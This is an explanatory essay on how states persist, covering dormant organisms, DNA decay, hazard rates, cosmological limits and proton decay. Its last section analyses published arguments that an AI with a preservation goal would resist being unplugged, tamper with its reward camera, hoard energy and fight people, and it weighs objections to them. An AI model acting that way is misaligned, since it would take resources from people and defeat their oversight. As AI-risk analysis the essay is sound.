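Some organisms go further and stop almost all metabolism. Certain bacteria form spores with a dry core and a tough coat. Seeds dry out as they ripen, and many tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, survive losing nearly all their water. The contents of a dried cell set into a glass in which molecules hardly move, so most reactions slow drastically. The cell also has almost no liquid water, so it has no ion gradients to maintain. The dried organism is metastable, and its lifetime, like a magnetic grain's, depends on energy barriers.

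The barriers don't stop all damage, and a dormant organism can't repair any of it until it wakes. Losses vary widely among seeds. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried bottles of seeds from about 20 species in Michigan. When researchers opened one in 2021, almost all the seeds that still grew were moth mullein. A date palm has grown from a seed about 2,000 years old found at Masada, in the dry air near the Dead Sea. Tardigrades have revived after 30 years in a freezer, but dried ones don't last nearly as long at room temperature.

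In their review *The Unresolved Paradox of Viable Microorganisms in Ancient Halite*, Renshaw and Liu (2026) report that the number of spores in lake and seabed mud that can still grow halves roughly every 300 to 500 years. At a half-life of 500 years, about one in a million survives 10,000 years. Radiation also limits how long spores survive in salt crystals, because the crystals contain tiny pockets of brine whose potassium is slightly radioactive. According to one calculation cited in the review, this radiation would reduce the chance of finding a living spore in such a pocket to 1 in 25,000 after 17 to 109 million years, depending on the amount of potassium and the spores' resistance. Researchers who reported reviving a bacterium from 250-million-year-old salt therefore need to explain how it avoided or repaired the damage, and critics suspect modern contamination.

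### How fast DNA breaks without repair

Ancient bones give a direct measure of unrepaired damage. Allentoft and colleagues (2012), in *The half-life of DNA in bone*, analysed 158 dated bones of the moa, an extinct New Zealand bird. At an average burial temperature of 13.1 °C, each link in the DNA chain had a chance of breaking of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A stretch of 242 letters stays whole only if none of its links breaks, so its half-life is

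ln 2 / (242 × 5.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 521 years

At the same rate, a bacterial genome of four million letters would break in about 22 places a year. An active bacterium repairs such breaks routinely, while a spore has to repair all of them when it germinates.

The rate of DNA decay depends strongly on conditions. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* finds that DNA decays about 14 times as fast there as in Greenland and Alaska. Pressed plants lose DNA faster still. *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments* reports a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year for them, which would give the 242-letter stretch a half-life of 14 years. That rate is a rough average, because age explained just 13 percent of the variation between specimens. As an example of much slower decay, *DNA storage* cites a prediction that a 30-letter fragment in bone at −5 °C has a half-life of 158,000 years.

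Renshaw and Liu describe a study in which researchers recovered bacterial DNA 4,000 letters long from permafrost 400,000 to 600,000 years old. DNA of that length in bone at −5 °C has a predicted half-life of about 1,200 years, so no intact copy should remain after 400,000 years. The same samples gave off carbon dioxide, a sign of slow metabolism, and the oldest DNA came mainly from bacteria that don't form spores. The researchers concluded that a cell lasts longer if it spends a little energy on repair than if it goes completely dormant. Colder ground would also slow the decay, but samples 740,000 years old yielded neither long DNA nor signs of respiration.

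### Staying intact and staying ready

Comparing cells in different states gives a rough idea of how much of a cell's upkeep energy goes into staying intact. Kempes and colleagues estimate that the cells that survive on the least energy use about a thousandth as much for upkeep, per unit volume, as laboratory cultures do. On that basis, some 99.9 percent of a laboratory culture's upkeep energy goes into staying ready to grow as soon as food arrives and repairing damage from an active metabolism. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the sediment where such low-energy cells live is often colder than a culture flask, and cold also slows damage.

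Living things use energy to stay ready even when nothing happens. *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation* reports that bacteria that had grown slowly before their food ran out used less energy for upkeep and survived longer. Animals can also cut back. According to *Hypoxic Induced Decrease in Oxygen Consumption in Cuttlefish (Sepia officinalis)*, cuttlefish without food reduced protein synthesis by 63 percent and oxygen use by 36 percent.

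In a resting mammal, the division between maintenance and other uses of energy is less clear. Protein synthesis uses about a fifth of the energy, and DNA repair uses almost none. Many of the proteins replaced were not damaged, so replacing damaged parts takes less than a fifth. The proton leak and much of the ion pumping support body heat and fast nerve signals. But a mammal must keep pumping ions to stay intact, because its water-filled cells would otherwise swell. A dried tardigrade doesn't need to pump ions, but it can't move, feed or repair itself until it gets wet.

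## Can a state be held forever on a finite supply of energy?

A fixed barrier or a fixed repair scheme can hold a state for a very long time, but not forever. It always leaves some hazard rate h, so the chance of surviving for a time t is exp(−ht), which tends to zero as t grows, however small h is. A bit with a mean life of 10¹⁰⁰ years has a 37 percent chance of lasting that long and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten times as long.

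To have any chance of lasting forever, the state needs a hazard rate that keeps falling. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of surviving forever is

exp(−∫h(t)dt), with the integral running over all future time

For this chance to be at least 1 − d, the total hazard must be at most −ln(1 − d), which is close to d when d is small. A 99 percent chance of lasting forever therefore requires a total hazard of at most about 0.01 over all future time.

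This requirement applies to a state that must never fail, even briefly. If short lapses are acceptable, a state at equilibrium can last forever without an energy supply, as long as its surroundings don't change. The bead, for example, always returns to the deeper of its two wells.

### A barrier that keeps growing

The hazard rate from heat is exp(−B/kT)/t₀, where B is the energy barrier. If the barrier grows with elapsed time t as c kT ln t, the hazard rate falls as 1/tᶜ. The total hazard over all time is finite if c is greater than 1 and infinite if c equals 1, so the barrier has to grow slightly faster than kT ln t to keep the total finite.

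For example, a barrier of 44.9 kT gives one bit a 99 percent chance of lasting ten years if t₀ is a nanosecond. If the barrier starts at that height and rises by 1.1 kT × ln(1 + t), with t in years, the bit has a 99 percent chance of lasting forever:

| Elapsed time | Barrier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9 kT |
| 1,000 years | 52.5 kT |
| 10¹⁰ years | 70.2 kT |
| 10¹⁰⁰ years | 298 kT |

If the factor were 1 instead of 1.1, the bit would still have a 79 percent chance of surviving 10¹⁰⁰ years, but its chance of lasting forever would be zero.

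The required barrier grows slowly but without limit. At 300 kelvin, 298 kT is 7.7 electronvolts, more than twice the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms. Higher barriers need more atoms acting together, as in a larger magnetic grain. With a finite supply of matter, the barrier eventually stops growing, and the hazard rate is constant from then on.

Lowering the temperature works as well as raising the barrier, because only the ratio B/kT matters. The same condition appears in simulated annealing, a search method that imitates slow cooling. The program moves among possible solutions and accepts worse ones less often as its "temperature" T falls. Unlike a memory, which should stay in its state, the program is meant to escape from traps, the poor solutions where it can get stuck. Hajek proved in 1988, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, that when T falls as c/ln(1 + t), the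 program's chance of being at a best solution tends to one if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest trap.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain why the cooling rate determines whether a program can stay trapped forever. The program makes an endless series of attempts to leave a trap of depth d*, and each succeeds with a probability of about exp(−d*/T). If these probabilities add up to infinity, infinitely many attempts succeed. If the program cools fast enough to make the sum finite, it may stay trapped forever. Likewise, a fixed barrier of height B can, with some probability, hold a bit of memory against heat forever if the temperature stays a little below B/(k ln(t/t₀)).

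### More and more copies

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, find the same logarithmic growth in the number of copies needed. Suppose each copy independently has a probability μ of being destroyed in each period, and the owner quickly replaces any that are lost. All N copies are destroyed in the same period with probability μᴺ, so if N is fixed, the data are eventually lost. If N grows slightly faster than ln t/ln(1/μ), where t is the archive's age in periods, the data have some chance of lasting forever. When μ is 1 percent a year, adding a copy each time the archive's age increases a hundredfold is just too slow, but adding one for each fiftyfold increase is enough.

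If the risk to each copy falls as 1/t by itself, a single backup is enough, because the chance of losing both copies in the same period falls as 1/t². If the risk is constant, the number of copies lost per year grows with the number in existence. The total energy needed to replace them grows without limit, so a finite supply can support the scheme only for a finite time.

Some dangers could also destroy all the copies at once. Adding more copies does not reduce these risks, so Sandberg and Armstrong expect them to dominate in practice. They call the possible instability of matter "the ultimate common-mode risk".

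### How long one kilogram lasts

Repairing damage that occurs at a constant rate uses energy in proportion to time. The scale of the supply is set by E = mc², which gives one kilogram of matter a rest energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The table shows how long this would last at several levels of upkeep described earlier, assuming complete conversion of the matter into usable energy:

| Use | Power | Duration |
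|---|---|---|
| Ideal correction of three copies, at 10⁻²⁰ joules a year | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ W | 9 × 10³⁶ years |
| A typical microbe under the seabed | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ W | 9 × 10²⁸ years |
| An idle 16-gigabit DRAM chip | 0.1 W | 29 billion years |
| A one-watt caretaker | 1 W | 2.9 billion years |
| A resting adult | 80 W | 36 million years |

No known device converts ordinary matter completely into energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's rest energy, enough to run the caretaker for 20 million years.

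In the first row, the energy lasts far longer than the data. Three copies that each last ten years, checked daily, preserve a value for only about 12,000 years on average. With 27 copies, the minimum energy for erasing the repair records rises to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules a year, and the kilogram lasts about 9 × 10³⁵ years. The chance of losing the value before then is roughly one in 10,000, if the copies fail independently and the checks never do harm. A modest increase in energy use therefore makes storage reliable enough for any finite period, but the supply still runs out.

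### Dyson's argument for endless activity

A finite supply could last forever if the yearly use fell quickly enough. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, argued that life in an expanding, cooling universe could achieve this. His argument has five steps:

1. Assume that life depends on structure, not on particular materials. A copy of a creature built for half the temperature then lives the same life at half the speed.
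2. Each moment of experience produces a fixed amount of entropy, about 10²³ bits for a human. The energy needed to remove it is proportional to the temperature T. The number of moments per second is also proportional to T, so the power is proportional to T².
3. If T falls as 1/tᵃ, with a greater than ½ and no greater than 1, the number of moments is infinite and the total energy is finite. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* calls this combination "Dyson's condition".
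4. The waste heat has to leave as radiation, but the most that a given number of electrons can radiate falls as T³. Below some temperature the creature produces heat faster than it can lose it, so it can't go on slowing down in this way.
5. The creature therefore hibernates for a growing share of the time, while its radiator keeps giving off heat.

In Dyson's example, the temperature of life, T, falls with time as t^(−3/8). When the universe is a hundred million times its present age, life runs at 0.3 kelvin and is awake for a thousandth of the time. By then it has used nine-tenths of its energy, and the last tenth is enough to last forever. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules in all, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

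A finite number of atoms can store only a finite number of digital bits, so Dyson suggested a memory that stores information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, an observer can measure the angle to more digits, so the memory's capacity grows with the logarithm of time.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that hibernation fails in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and a clock running amid thermal noise uses energy. A clock made of a finite number of particles also has a limited mean life, so it eventually breaks while everyone who could repair it is asleep. Hibernation therefore depends on holding a static state, the working condition of the clock, even though the clock's failure rate can't keep falling forever.

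Their second objection is that thermal contact with the surroundings eventually ends, because each particle in an expanding universe receives only a finite number of photons from the background radiation over all future time. A radiator's emission also falls exponentially once kT is smaller than the gaps between its energy levels, dropping far below the limit Dyson used. The radiator could avoid this only by growing along with the universe.

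Krauss and Starkman also calculate that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, even if the universe contains an infinite amount, because matter thins out faster than machines can gather it. In the one type of universe where gravity keeps forming larger and larger structures, they expect these structures to end as black holes. They add that the finite supply could still run metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

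In their view, reversible computing doesn't remove the limit, because a society with finite memory must erase old data to make room for new. Each erasure leaves the system in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only finitely many such states, so it can perform only a finite number of computations that require erasure. The argument applies less strongly to storage, because an undamaged record needs no computation. But if the record needs endless repairs, the same limit on erasure applies.

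Dyson replied that analog computers, which work with continuous quantities, could preserve his main conclusion, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013). In another reply, reported in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik argued that if the universe expands at slightly different rates in different directions, gravity creates temperature differences that could power a computer forever. *The Beginning and the End*, citing Dyson, adds that his scheme does not work if the expansion keeps accelerating.

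### The lowest temperature

Astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998, long after Dyson's lectures, and attribute it to dark energy. If the density of dark energy stays constant, every observer has a horizon, and no new signal from beyond it can reach them. Krauss and Starkman place this horizon about 18 billion light years away. *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that the finite volume inside the horizon limits the total information any civilisation can ever store and process.

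The horizon also has a temperature,

T = ħH/(2πk)

where H is the final expansion rate. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put it at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background radiation, now about 3 kelvin, will cool below this in roughly 1.4 trillion years. After that, the surroundings get no colder, and keeping anything below the horizon temperature takes a refrigerator. Krauss and Starkman note that the horizon's radiation can't serve as an energy source, because cooling a body takes more free energy than its rewarming can return.

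At the horizon temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. The energy in one kilogram is enough for about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ erasures, which would maintain the 27-copy archive for about 10⁶⁸ years at the same damage rate. The supply has to run out if there is a lowest temperature, but it might last forever if the temperature, and so the energy needed per erasure, could keep falling.

The horizon temperature also sets a minimum hazard rate from heat. At that temperature, a barrier of one electronvolt would be about 4 × 10³³ kT high, and the state's mean life in years would be a number with about 2 × 10³³ digits. The hazard rate would be tiny but constant, so the state would still be certain to be lost eventually. If dark energy fades instead, this minimum disappears, but Krauss and Starkman's objections about clocks and energy collection remain.

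### Does waiting for a colder universe help?

The Landauer bound is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits at the horizon temperature as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations might therefore store their energy and sleep until the universe cools to that temperature. They call this strategy aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. It would explain why astronomers see no sign of such civilisations.

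Collecting the full gain would be very slow, because at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin even a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of one erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ kelvin is more realistic, since quantum effects would then cause more errors than heat. The background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain would be a factor of about 3 × 10⁸.

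Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the argument treats the background radiation as the only place to put entropy. Much of the matter in the universe is out of equilibrium and can take up entropy itself. If a civilisation has one hot body and one cold one, it can run a heat engine between them, use the work to erase bits and put the entropy into the cold body. This can continue until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase is

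(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is the present entropy of the two bodies and S_max is their entropy once they have reached equilibrium with each other. The background temperature doesn't appear in the formula. Done reversibly, these erasures use up none of the later benefit of a colder universe, so waiting gains nothing.

Waiting does pay once a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature. The only remaining resource is then the difference between that matter and the cooling background. If matter with heat capacity C is at temperature T_R and the background is at T, the number of erasures is

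(C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Suppose both start at the same temperature and the background cools a hundredfold. A civilisation that waits until the end gets 94 units of C/(k ln 2). If it uses the temperature difference in two equal stages, each after a tenfold drop, it gets 13, and in four equal stages it gets 4. If it follows the background down continuously, it gets nothing, because no temperature difference ever develops. The dispute is therefore about which resources are available. Both groups agree that a store of energy that can't absorb entropy is more useful when the background is cold.

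A state behind a high barrier needs no erasures, so the energy required per erasure doesn't matter. Cooling the state does lower its hazard rate, but its owner can use a refrigerator instead of waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues describe cooling as unavoidably wasteful, and Bennett and colleagues reply that a reversible refrigerator can return the free energy when the system warms up again. Real insulation leaks heat, so keeping the state cold in warm surroundings would still take some power.

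An archive that relies on error correction can't postpone its repairs, because the damage would accumulate until the data were lost. It can postpone erasing the records of those repairs if it has enough blank memory. At the ideal rate, the 27-copy archive would fill about six terabytes by the time the background reached the horizon temperature. The used memory needs no protection, since its contents are waste, but the blank memory has to stay blank. Whether the delay saves free energy again depends on what resources are available. In either case the total number of erasures is finite.

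### Whether matter itself lasts

Every scheme so far needs matter to hold the state. Some theories of particle physics predict that protons decay, and Dyson said he assumed they were stable only for simplicity. Physicists have looked for such decays since 1996 with Super-Kamiokande, a large underground tank of pure water in Japan. Its latest searches used an exposure of 401,000 tonne-years, or about 1.3 × 10³⁵ proton-years. If the proton lifetime were 10³⁴ years, about 13 protons would have decayed in that exposure, and the detector would have detected only some of those decays.

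Three recent searches found no excess over the background from neutrinos made in the atmosphere. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺η and p → μ⁺η* (2024) looked for decays that produce an eta meson, a short-lived particle. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026) looked for decays with two neutral pions and found one candidate of each kind, consistent with background. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) covered decays with an invisible, massless particle. Each decay also produces a positron or its heavier relative, an antimuon. The limits below have a confidence level of 90 percent:

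| Other decay products | Least lifetime with a positron | Least lifetime with an antimuon |
|---|---|---|
| Eta meson | 1.4 × 10³⁴ years | 7.3 × 10³³ years |
| Two neutral pions | 7.2 × 10³³ years | 4.5 × 10³³ years |
| Invisible particle | 1.72 × 10³³ years | 6.1 × 10³² years |

Each limit covers only one kind of decay, so the proton's overall lifetime could be shorter if it decays another way. Bennett and colleagues cite a more cautious limit of about 10²⁹ years.

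If protons, and neutrons inside nuclei, have a lifetime of 10³⁴ years, a kilogram of matter would lose one particle about every 17 million years. Error correction could repair such isolated damage, but after 10³⁴ years nearly two-thirds of the kilogram would be gone. The fuel that could in principle run the 27-copy archive for 9 × 10³⁵ years would mostly decay before the archive could use it.

Even if protons are stable, atoms move by quantum tunnelling, which cooling doesn't stop. Dyson estimated that an atom takes exp(27√A) vibration periods to tunnel past its neighbours, where A is its atomic weight. He assumed a barrier about 1.4 electronvolts high and 0.05 nanometres thick. The formula gives 10⁶⁵ years for iron. Over longer times, a piece of solid iron flows like a liquid and becomes a sphere, losing any inscription. For carbon, the formula gives only about 10¹⁹ years, although the barriers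 in diamond are higher than the one Dyson assumed.

Dyson calculated that nuclear reactions, which also proceed by tunnelling, turn all remaining matter into iron after about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years. Any piece of matter heavier than the smallest possible black hole can eventually collapse into one. Under the hypothesis about this minimum mass that Dyson considered most likely, dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across last forever. A round iron grain of that size could then persist without any supply of energy, but it could not preserve anything written on it.

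## Why might an AI told only to preserve an outcome go on needing energy?

Some goals consist only of keeping something as it is, such as keeping a manuscript legible or a lake clean. Several researchers have argued that an AI with such a goal would seek far more energy than the object itself uses, possibly all the energy it could reach. They argue this even though the AI has nothing to produce and the object may use no energy at all, as with a glass plate in a dry vault.

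The argument depends on how the AI makes decisions. In the simplest version, having a goal means choosing the action with the highest expected score, which is the average score over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the score is 1 when a record is intact and 0 when it isn't, the AI picks the action that makes an intact record most likely.

### Why a finite goal may have no stopping point

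Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteract these drives. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists methods such a system would use, including hardening itself physically, storing its data redundantly with error detection, and spreading its information over different places. These correspond to the barriers, error correction and backup copies that protect any stored state. His main example is a chess robot built to win as many games as possible. It would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while it is off.

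An AI told to keep a record intact has a finite goal, unlike the chess robot, which can always win another game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to finite goals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI only has to make a million paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still some chance that its memory of doing so is false. More checking reduces that chance, so an AI with no other goal scores higher by continuing to check, and to build equipment for checking, than by stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, applies the same reasoning to an AI that wants only ten paperclips. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* calls this the "over-verification problem".

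Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that even an AI that generates its own reward, and has no other use for the outside world, may keep acquiring free energy, space and time so that nothing can interrupt it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached a similar conclusion in 2022 about reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Their article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains the argument using a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the AI as its reward.

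1. The number on the box and the number the camera sees have always matched, so the AI can't tell which of them determines its reward.
2. A rational AI tests this if the test puts little reward at risk, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
3. The reward matches the paper. From then on, the AI tries to maximise the number the camera sees, whatever the box displays.
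4. Once the camera sees a 1, the AI only has to keep it that way. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people could damage the camera, and more energy can always lower the risk.

In the last step of their argument, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that an AI with a preservation goal would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that this would leave no energy for growing food. The conclusion is based on the assumptions that the AI starts without strong convictions about which number matters and that it can overcome human opposition. Cohen and his colleagues don't estimate how much risk each extra joule removes.

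According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an AI will use all the energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more joule. In the page's example, an AI that maximises the chance that a button stays pressed would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them. Using up one more star might raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

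Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader argument about AIs with many goals in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if most of its goals are easy to satisfy, an AI would still prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources if one goal can never be fully satisfied, if it can never be certain of having achieved one, or if it wants to defend something until the end of time. In the last case, it would build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

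An AI told only to preserve an outcome might keep using energy to check that the state still holds and to protect it from later loss. Ordinary measurement error gives it little reason to keep checking. If a sensor is wrong once in a thousand readings and its errors are independent, the chance that ten agreeing readings are all wrong is only about 10⁻³⁰. More readings don't reduce doubt about a false memory or a fault that affects every sensor in the same way, which is why Bostrom's example uses that kind of doubt.

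### What a sealed record needs

Suppose an AI has to keep a trillion-bit record intact for 10,000 years. The bits are marks in a glass plate at 300 kelvin in a sealed vault. The estimates below are rough and depend on the assumptions given with them.

The thermodynamic minimum energy for keeping the record is zero if a small risk of errors is acceptable. With a barrier of 79 kT per bit, there is a 99 percent chance that heat won't flip any bits in 10,000 years. An AI that reversed every flip would need very little energy. The expected number of flips over the whole period is only 0.01, and reversing one takes at least about 32 kT at this level of reliability, so the minimum is about 0.3 kT, or 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Writing the plate takes at least 100 kilojoules, at 100 nanojoules per bit, but is done only once.

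Sensors and repair equipment use much more, mainly because they wear out. An instrument that reads 250 megabytes per second can check the whole plate in 500 seconds. If it draws 100 watts and runs once a year, it uses 1.6 milliwatts on average. If it lasts 20 years and making a new one takes 10 gigajoules, about the energy in a quarter of a tonne of oil, replacing it takes 16 watts on average, 10,000 times the power used for the checks.

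Protection from rare natural hazards takes energy mostly at the start. Suppose a vault contains about a thousand tonnes of concrete and steel, takes 10¹² joules to build and lasts 10,000 years on average before a disaster destroys it. One vault has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. With ten vaults far apart, each holding a copy, the chance of losing all ten in that time is about 1 percent. Building them takes 10¹³ joules, which averages 32 watts over 10,000 years. A large asteroid could destroy all ten, so the AI might also put a copy in space. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, and real rockets use more than ten times as much. A one-tonne capsule would take roughly as much energy as another vault.

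The AI itself could easily use more energy than all of this. A server that runs a large AI model draws about 10 kilowatts. If it ran all the time, it would use 3 × 10¹⁵ joules in 10,000 years, about 200 times as much as the instruments and the ten vaults together. If it ran for one hour a month, it would average 14 watts. Replacement servers would add to both figures.

| Demand | Energy at the start | Average power afterwards |
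|---|---|---|
| Holding the bits against heat | 10⁵ J to write the plate | None, or 4 × 10⁻³³ W to reverse flips |
| Sensors and repair | 10¹⁰ J | 16 W |
| Ten vaults | 10¹³ J | None |
| The AI itself | Energy to make the server | 14 W if mostly off, 10,000 W if always on |
| Defence against people and other systems | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

Even with the server always on, the first four demands add up to less energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in a fiftieth of a second. An AI that had to meet only these demands would have no reason to compete with anyone for energy.

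### Why defence has no physical ceiling

An engineer can estimate the hazard rates of heat and earthquakes and decide how much protection is enough, because neither responds to the defences against it. But a thief stopped by a thicker door can bring a bigger drill, and an AI that wants to alter the record can look for weaknesses the defender has missed. The necessary defence therefore depends on the skill, resources and motives of possible attackers, which can't be worked out from the physics of the record.

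A simple model that economists use for conflicts shows how quickly the demand for energy can grow. If the defender commits resources d and the attacker commits a, the attacker wins with probability a/(a + d). Keeping this risk to 1 percent takes 99 times the attacker's resources, and keeping it to 0.1 percent takes 999 times. If the attacker's resources double, the defender's must double too to keep the risk the same. In such a contest, the defender's energy use is limited only by how much energy it can reach. Real defences can do much better than the model, for example when hiding a record is far easier than finding it.

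The AI doesn't need to defend the record if nobody knows about it or has any reason to change it. But if the AI can't rule out future attackers, including those Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, it can always assign them some probability, so it may still have a reason to defend the record.

### Which demands come from maximising

The energy needed to make a risk ten times smaller varies enormously with the source of the risk:

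| Source of risk | What makes it ten times smaller | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | A barrier 2.3 kT higher for each bit | 10⁻⁸ J for the whole plate, in principle |
| Local disasters | Five more vaults | 5 × 10¹² J |
| An attacker with fixed resources, in the model above | About ten times the defence | About nine times what the defender already uses |
| An attacker who always matches the defender | Nothing | No amount is enough |

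Protection against heat takes so little energy that thermodynamics alone can't create a large demand for it. Making the thermal risk 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller means raising the energy barrier by another 230 kT per bit, or about a millionth of a joule for the whole plate. No known glass has barriers that high, but extra copies have a similar effect. Fire and theft would be the main dangers long before the thermal risk became that small.

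Thermodynamics implies that instruments and servers need power while they run, but not that the AI has to run them. Whether it does depends on how likely the record is to survive without them and how high a probability of survival the goal requires. For any stated probability below certainty, a finite number of vaults is enough to protect against independent local disasters. An AI told to make the probability as high as possible has no stated figure at which to stop, so it would keep building vaults.

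Arbital's condition doesn't depend on the size of the improvement. An AI with no other goals would prefer a risk of 10⁻¹⁰¹ to one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even if it needed another star to get there. But if the AI valued anything else even slightly, that could easily outweigh so small an improvement. The argument for unlimited demand is therefore strongest when the AI's other goals give it no reason to leave the star alone, or when more energy would reduce a serious remaining threat.

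### Whether the record needs a caretaker

A durable object may be safest if everyone leaves it alone. The AI could write the plates, bury them at ten sites and switch itself off. The record would then need no power, and the AI's own upkeep, the largest demand in the estimate, would disappear.

Whether a maximising AI would do this depends on whether its presence makes the record safer. It could respond to new threats and rebuild any destroyed vault. Prompt repair would make losing every copy far less likely, as with the three repaired copies of a bit. But its presence also brings risks. Each inspection may damage a plate or break a seal, and a running server shows outsiders where to look. If these risks exceed those the AI removes, even a strict maximiser should seal the vault and stop running.

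*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* makes a related objection about resources. Suppose an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the Earth to recount this year's paperclips might set off a geological disaster or provoke human resistance, either of which could stop next year's production. After thousands of recounts, each of these dangers is more likely than a mistake in the count, so the AI does better by leaving the Earth alone.

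The same reasoning applies to the record, which has to survive next year as well as this year. It is a good argument against endless checking, because more checking soon removes very little doubt. It is a weaker argument against defence. If people might destroy the record, provoking them is risky, but so is leaving them able to do it. An AI that expected to lose a conflict would have good reason to avoid attention. Cohen and his colleagues consider an AI that expects to win, and for such an AI the objection may fail.

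Gallow, a philosopher, gives an example in which gathering resources clearly gets in the way of an AI's goal. The AI has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any time it spends acquiring power delays the milk. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* replies that the AI might fetch the milk first and then turn the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. Urgency gives even less protection in the case of the record, because the plate is already in place and the AI has 10,000 years to work on making the plate safer.

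### How much the general results show

Philosophers have also questioned the broader claim behind these examples, known as instrumental convergence. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would adopt many of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring power and resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together. Applied to the record, they are:

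1. More energy would improve the record's chance of survival.
2. The AI would try to get more energy.
3. The AI would try to get so much that, if it succeeded, it would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim needs more support than the one before it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise value the record without being willing to sacrifice everything else to make it slightly safer.

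Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that one insatiable goal among many is enough. That holds if the AI's other goals are compatible with taking everything. An AI that also wanted a watch and a suit could have both and still use the rest of the planet to guard the record. But if it also wanted to keep forests standing, it would have to weigh each new fortress against the trees it replaced. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI's other goals would include any that favour leaving resources alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI's real preferences to differ radically from those its makers intended. Thorstad answers that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, and that anyone who expects a more capable AI to ignore them must argue for that claim.

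In some formal models, the answer follows from the assumptions. Thorstad describes a 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that divides the universe into regions. An AI moves resources between regions to maximise the total value of their states. It prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources are worth more elsewhere. If the AI cares only about the region with the vault, it will strip every other region as long as the vault benefits. This result depends on the AI's indifference to the other regions, which the model doesn't show to be likely in a real AI.

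Thorstad also objects to treating an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity while modelling its mind as a simple reward maximiser. Training rewards a system for certain outputs, but the system may learn aims and ways of reasoning quite different from maximising the reward. This objection applies to the camera argument, which assumes that a highly capable AI will still care above all about the number it receives.

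In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow examines Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, such as making paperclips, and asks what an AI with an arbitrary goal would be likely to do. As Thorstad reports, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an AI's designers, only a few tendencies are likely to be widespread: preserving options, preserving present goals and leaving less of the future to chance. This result doesn't imply a large demand for energy, because an AI guarding a record could leave less to chance by burying ten plates.

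General results about arbitrary goals matter less when the goal is known. If designers built an AI whose only goal was to make the survival of a record as likely as possible, its demands would follow from that goal even if most other AI systems behaved quite differently. Arbital presents convergence as what happens by default. It accepts that designers could build exceptions, but argues that this takes deliberate effort and that a failed attempt leaves an AI that seeks resources. Thorstad responds that predictions should take the designers' likely choices into account, and that some of the threats in the models have simple technical fixes.

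### An AI that settles for good enough

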